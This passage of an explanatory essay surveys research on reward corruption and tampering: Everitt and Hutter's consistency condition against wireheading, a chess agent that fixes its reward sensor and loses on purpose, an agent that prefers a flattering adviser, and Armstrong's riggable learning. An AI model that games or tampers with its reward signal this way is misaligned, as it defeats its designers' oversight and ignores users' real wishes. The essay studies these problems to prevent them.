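Learning the utility depends on the limit q, which the agent can show to be too low but cannot confirm. If three rooms show 0 and two show 1, at least two rooms are corrupt, so the agent can reject a limit of one. But if all five rooms agree, either none is corrupt or all five are. As Everitt and colleagues point out, without such a limit the agent cannot tell a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. The reversed world from the earlier sections is an example of the second kind. The designer rules it out by setting q or by declaring some states safe, and the agent has to assume that the designer is right.

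### Which sources meet the conditions

Ordinary rewards do not meet the conditions unless every state is safe or none is corrupt, because the reward observed in each state gives information only about that state. Everitt and colleagues compare three richer sources of evidence.

A supervisor's careful evaluations can describe any situation, and the agent can receive them in the laboratory, which is a safe state because the agent's makers have checked its sensors there. Stories can also describe any situation, and an agent can hear them in many places, so a majority vote may work. Human actions are less useful because they mainly reveal the relative value of states that the person could soon reach.

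Their example of this weakness uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's reward function from her actions and helps her pursue it. Suppose a robot and a woman move together between two rooms. The robot can choose the room itself or let her steer. When it lets her steer in the second room, its camera always shows her steering to stay there, but half the time they end up in the first room. She may want the second room and have poor control, or she may want the first room and have equally poor control, while the camera misreads her movements in the second room. Both explanations predict the same observations. In the first room her steering has no effect, so the robot learns nothing there about her wishes. It considers a faulty camera less likely, so it stays in the second room permanently, though she may want the first.

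The theorem is stated in terms of the number of places, which need not be independent sources. If all the stories share an author's prejudice, the robot will hear the same error in every room, and every room is then corrupt under the definition. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumption fits faulty sensors better than irrational people or mistaken evaluations. They recommend combining sources and compare this to how people learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

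### An agent with two sets of beliefs

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to make utility learnable using only an ordinary reward signal. "Wireheading" means seizing control of one's own reward signal, as Ring and Orseau's agents do with the delusion box. Everitt and Hutter's agent uses rewards as evidence about a hidden utility function, and a restriction on its actions stops it from gaining by corrupting that evidence.

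The agent has two belief distributions. B predicts what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r there. C concerns what is valuable: C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. C also implies a probability for each reward, on the assumption that rewards are honest:

C(r | s) = Σ C(u), summed over the utility functions u with u(s) = r.

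If an action fixes the sensor at 1, a reward of 1 has probability 1 under B, but under C it still has only the probability that the state is truly worth 1. The agent can detect tampering from this mismatch without a list of tampering actions.

The agent scores an action by

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over states, rewards and utility functions.

Here C(u | s, r) is what the agent would believe about utility after seeing reward r in state s. An agent using this formula alone maximizes expected reward, because only functions with u(s) = r remain after reward r, so the average of u(s) is r. Everitt and Hutter therefore add a consistency condition, which allows an action only if B(r | s) equals C(r | s) for every reward r in every state the action may lead to.

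The no-wireheading theorem follows from Bayes's rule, which gives C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). Under the condition, B(r | s) in the score cancels C(r | s) in the denominator. Summing over r then leaves

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent gains nothing by changing it, but it can still learn. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, deciding to look in the fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk there should.

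### A chess player that might want to lose

Their worked example is a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose, and can set its reward sensor to any value. It considers two utility functions.

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, the true one | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

Without the consistency condition, the agent loses on purpose and makes the sensor always read 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is impossible under u₁, so the agent becomes certain of u₂, under which a loss is worth 1. This beats the neutral position, worth 0 under both functions. The agent has steered its beliefs towards the less likely function because that function is easier to satisfy.

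The condition forbids this action because B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it probability 1/3. The condition allows losing with an honest sensor, but the value of doing so is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The agent therefore prefers the neutral position.

The condition is weaker against a sensor that reverses the sign of the reward. After a loss with a reversed sensor, B assigns a probability of 2/3 to a reward of 1, while C assigns 1/3, so the agent is not allowed to choose that action. Everitt and Hutter list the action as permitted, but by their own definition it would be permitted only if the two functions were equally probable beforehand, which would make both probabilities 1/2. An agent that took the action in that case would become certain of the wrong function. The theorem ensures only that the agent has no motive to take it.

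The agent also needs the sensor to be accurate from the start. Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. They consider this assumption natural because designers already rely on it, but the agent cannot check it. If somebody wired the sensor backwards before the agent started, the agent would treat each reversed reward as true and learn the reversed utility function, even though it had not tampered with the sensor.

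### Two trusted states

The designers must also make B and C agree wherever the sensor is honest. Everitt and Hutter tested a way to do this in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: honest, sign-reversing, fixed at −3 and fixed at +3. The model had seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward-maximizer always chose a state with the sensor fixed at +3. The new agent could usually choose only among states with an honest sensor, because the other settings failed the consistency condition.

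The agent used two trusted states to obtain C from B. The designers guaranteed that the sensor was honest in these states, so the probability that B gives to each reward must equal the total probability of the utility functions that assign that reward. Each state gives seven equations for ten unknown probabilities, so one state is too few, but two well-chosen states were enough to recover all ten.

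Those ten numbers are the prior, favouring simple functions, that the experimenters had built into B. To find the true function, the agent still needs true rewards, which trusted states can also supply. A reward from one trusted state can sort the ten candidates into at most seven groups. Rewards from two trusted states have up to 49 possible combinations, so two may be enough to single out the right function. This depends on the list of candidates being short. If every computable utility function is a candidate, some agree in all the trusted states and disagree everywhere else. The designers must then supply a prior that links the trusted states to the others, as well as the guarantee that the trusted states give true rewards.

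Everitt and Hutter leave open whether Solomonoff-style universal priors can serve as B and C. One obstacle is that the condition requires equal probabilities, while changing the universal machine can change the odds between hypotheses by a constant factor. Suppose C gives u₁ odds of 2 to 1, but the universal machine used for B adds three bits in its favour, making the odds 16 to 1. After an honest loss, B then assigns probability 16/17 to a reward of −1, while C assigns 2/3, so the condition bars the agent from an action that involves no tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest that two such priors may be consistent enough, and ask how much mismatch their theorem can tolerate.

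The theorem also covers only an agent that acts once. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter describe a related test for whole policies. A policy passes only if the agent's expected future belief about each reward function equals its present belief. They warn that sometimes no policy passes, for example when the agent can already predict everything its reward-learning component will conclude.

### The expert and the fool

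A designer can instead tell the agent how reliable each source is, which means specifying the likelihood. Everitt and Hutter's report on reward tampering illustrates this with an agent that brings rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The user may like or dislike each kind of object, and the agent can ask two advisers, an expert who reports the user's preferences correctly and a fool who approves of everything.

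An agent that takes all advice at face value prefers to ask the fool. In a simplified version, the user wants diamonds, the expert has already said so, and the agent has two actions left. It can try twice to collect a diamond, with a one in four chance each time, for an expected reward of 0.5. Or it can ask the fool, who always says "rock", and then collect a rock, which never fails. The agent chooses the second option because it earns a reward of 1 by the fool's standard, although the rock is worth nothing to the user.

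A Bayesian agent with the correct likelihood avoids this mistake. Under that likelihood, the fool says "rock" whatever the user wants, so the answer leaves the agent's odds unchanged and asking wastes time. If the designer wrongly gives both advisers equal credibility, Everitt and Hutter expect the agent to ask both and use an average of their answers.

If the agent asks repeatedly, the damage can be worse than averaging. Suppose the user does not want rocks and the agent starts with even odds. The expert, who is right nine times in ten in this variation, says no. The fool says yes each time, and the agent treats the answers as independent.

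| What the designer specifies | Odds after the expert's answer | After one answer from the fool | After three answers from the fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| the expert is right nine times in ten, the fool is uninformative | 9 to 1 against rocks | 9 to 1 against | 9 to 1 against |
| both are right nine times in ten | 9 to 1 against rocks | even | 81 to 1 in favour |
| the fool is right nine times in ten, the expert is uninformative | even | 9 to 1 in favour | 729 to 1 in favour |

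If the agent asked more questions, it would discover that the fool never says no. It might conclude that the fool's answers are uninformative, but the record would look the same if the user wanted everything, the fool were accurate and the expert were often wrong. To reject this second explanation, the agent needs a prior belief that users seldom want everything or that experts are seldom wrong.

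### Learning whom to trust

Recent work on learning from human preferences tries to estimate advisers' reliability from data. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies a method that learns a reward function and a trust value for each expert, where the trust value can mark the expert as reliable, uninformative or systematically reversed. The paper proves that a fixed set of comparisons determines rewards and trust only up to a change of scale and origin. It separately examines what prevents the learned ranking from being the reverse of the true one.

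Suppose two experts choose outcome A over outcome B 88 per cent of the time, and a third does so 12 per cent of the time. Under the logistic choice rule, A's utility may be 2 higher than B's, with two reliable experts and one who reverses every comparison, or B's may be 2 higher than A's, with one reliable expert and two who reverse every comparison. Both explanations give exactly the same probabilities, so these choices alone cannot show which outcome is better.

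The method's starting point resolves this choice. The method begins by trusting every expert equally and assigning every outcome the same reward, so its first step follows the majority. If most experts are reliable, this leads to the true ranking. As with the vote among rooms, the agent can learn from the data which experts disagree with the majority, but not that the majority is right.

Preferences between responses also do not determine the level or scale of utility. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the utility of a response as varying around a mean r with standard deviation s. Adding the same constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, does not change how responses compare. The paper therefore proposes also asking people whether a response's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Suppose utility is normally distributed,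 the thresholds are 0 and 1, and people place a response above them 84 and 50 per cent of the time, respectively. The mean must be 1, because the utility exceeds 1 half the time. The standard deviation must be about 1, because 84 per cent of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean, which here is 0.

The thresholds work like the freezing and boiling points of water in calibrating a thermometer. They can also expose some faults. If a labeller reversed every answer, more responses would appear to exceed the higher threshold than the lower one, which is impossible. But a labeller who consistently judged by some other utility function would give coherent answers, and the method would learn that function instead. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the answers refer to the utility the designer cares about.

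### Guarantees for partly corrupted feedback

Other papers from 2025 and 2026 prove that learning succeeds when feedback is mostly or approximately right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed reward function and corrects it with feedback on the agent's behaviour. The method's total regret over T rounds is at most a constant times the square root of T, so the bound on average regret per round falls towards zero as T grows. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the true value of a course of events is a weighted sum of known features. The designer chooses the features and the agent learns only their weights, so if the features omit something the user values, no choice of weights can express it.

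*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) allows some feedback to be false. It measures an agent's performance by its average result in the worst fraction α of cases, and assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state. The bound on regret contains a term that grows with C/α, where C is the total amount of corruption. Each unit of corruption therefore adds twenty times as much to the bound when performance is measured over the worst 5 per cent of cases as when it is measured over all cases. If C stays fixed, corruption adds less to the bound per episode as the number of episodes grows. If C grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the bound no longer guarantees that regret per episode approaches zero.

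*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) gives bounds for several agents that learn from a fixed set of records, a fraction ε of which is corrupt. It assumes that rewards are linear in known features.

An agent cannot in general learn from its feedback how much of that feedback is corrupt. The designer has to supply a limit on the corruption, as with the reward channel in the corridor.

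*Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) studies agents that must judge the reliability of feedback from their own learning. In one experiment, a simulated running robot received true rewards for the first 30 per cent of its training. For the next 40 per cent, random numbers replaced 30 per cent of its rewards, and then all the rewards were true again. The robot received no signal when the phases changed. A learner may notice such a change because the corrupted rewards disturb a pattern it has already learned, but if a channel reverses every reward from the first step to the last, the learner has no pattern from true rewards to compare them with.

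### Removing the motive to manipulate

Even when good evidence is available, an agent may prefer to avoid or distort it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while they act on it, and defines two properties that limit how far such an agent can control what it learns.

A learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history. It is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the average reward function it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the probabilities of the reward functions, and the agent only discovers those facts:

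P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over environments μ.

Here h is the history, and P(R | μ) is a rule that links each environment to reward functions. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1. Whether this process has the two properties depends on what the child believes about its parents.

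| The child's belief about the answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Property |
|---|---|---|
| the parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | none, because both give the same answer | uninfluenceable |
| the four combinations of answers are equally likely | may change the answer, but not in a predictable direction | unriggable but influenceable |
| the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | decides the career | riggable |

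An unriggable process can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and gives it the goal that its own side should win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

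Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example in a small grid, where the agent had to walk to a parent, some money or a stethoscope, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. They compared the ordinary learner with a counterfactual one, whose goal was whatever it would have learned if it had followed a fixed policy of asking the mother. They treated the mother's answer as the correct goal.

| Expected answers | What the ordinary learner does | Value by its own standard | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the counterfactual learner |
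|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| both agree, with either answer equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

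In the first row, the agent wastes steps, which lowers its reward under both possible goals. In the second, it knows what it would learn and avoids learning it, because it can count half the value of the money as long as it stays uncertain. The counterfactual learner does neither, because its actions can't change what the mother would have said.

An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong goal. Replacing every reward function in its rule P(R | μ) with its negative gives another uninfluenceable process, because the new rule still depends only on facts about the environment. An agent that uses the new process draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. A process that ignores all evidence and always returns the same reward function is also uninfluenceable. The designer's rule therefore determines what the evidence means, and in the experiment that rule is to treat the mother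 as right.

*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) shows that an environment in this framework contains both the world's dynamics and the user's true reward function, which Everitt and Hutter represent separately. An environment is therefore a utility-dynamics pair, which lets us connect the framework to the earlier impossibility proof. An uninfluenceable agent that starts with odds of 8 to 1 between the faithful and reversed pairs has no reason to tamper with its evidence, but its odds never change because the pairs are equivalent.

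The property is still useful when the evidence can identify utility. It removes the agent's motive to manipulate its sources, so the agent has no reason to corrupt the rooms whose votes it needs or to avoid an adviser it knows to be right. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide much in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one.
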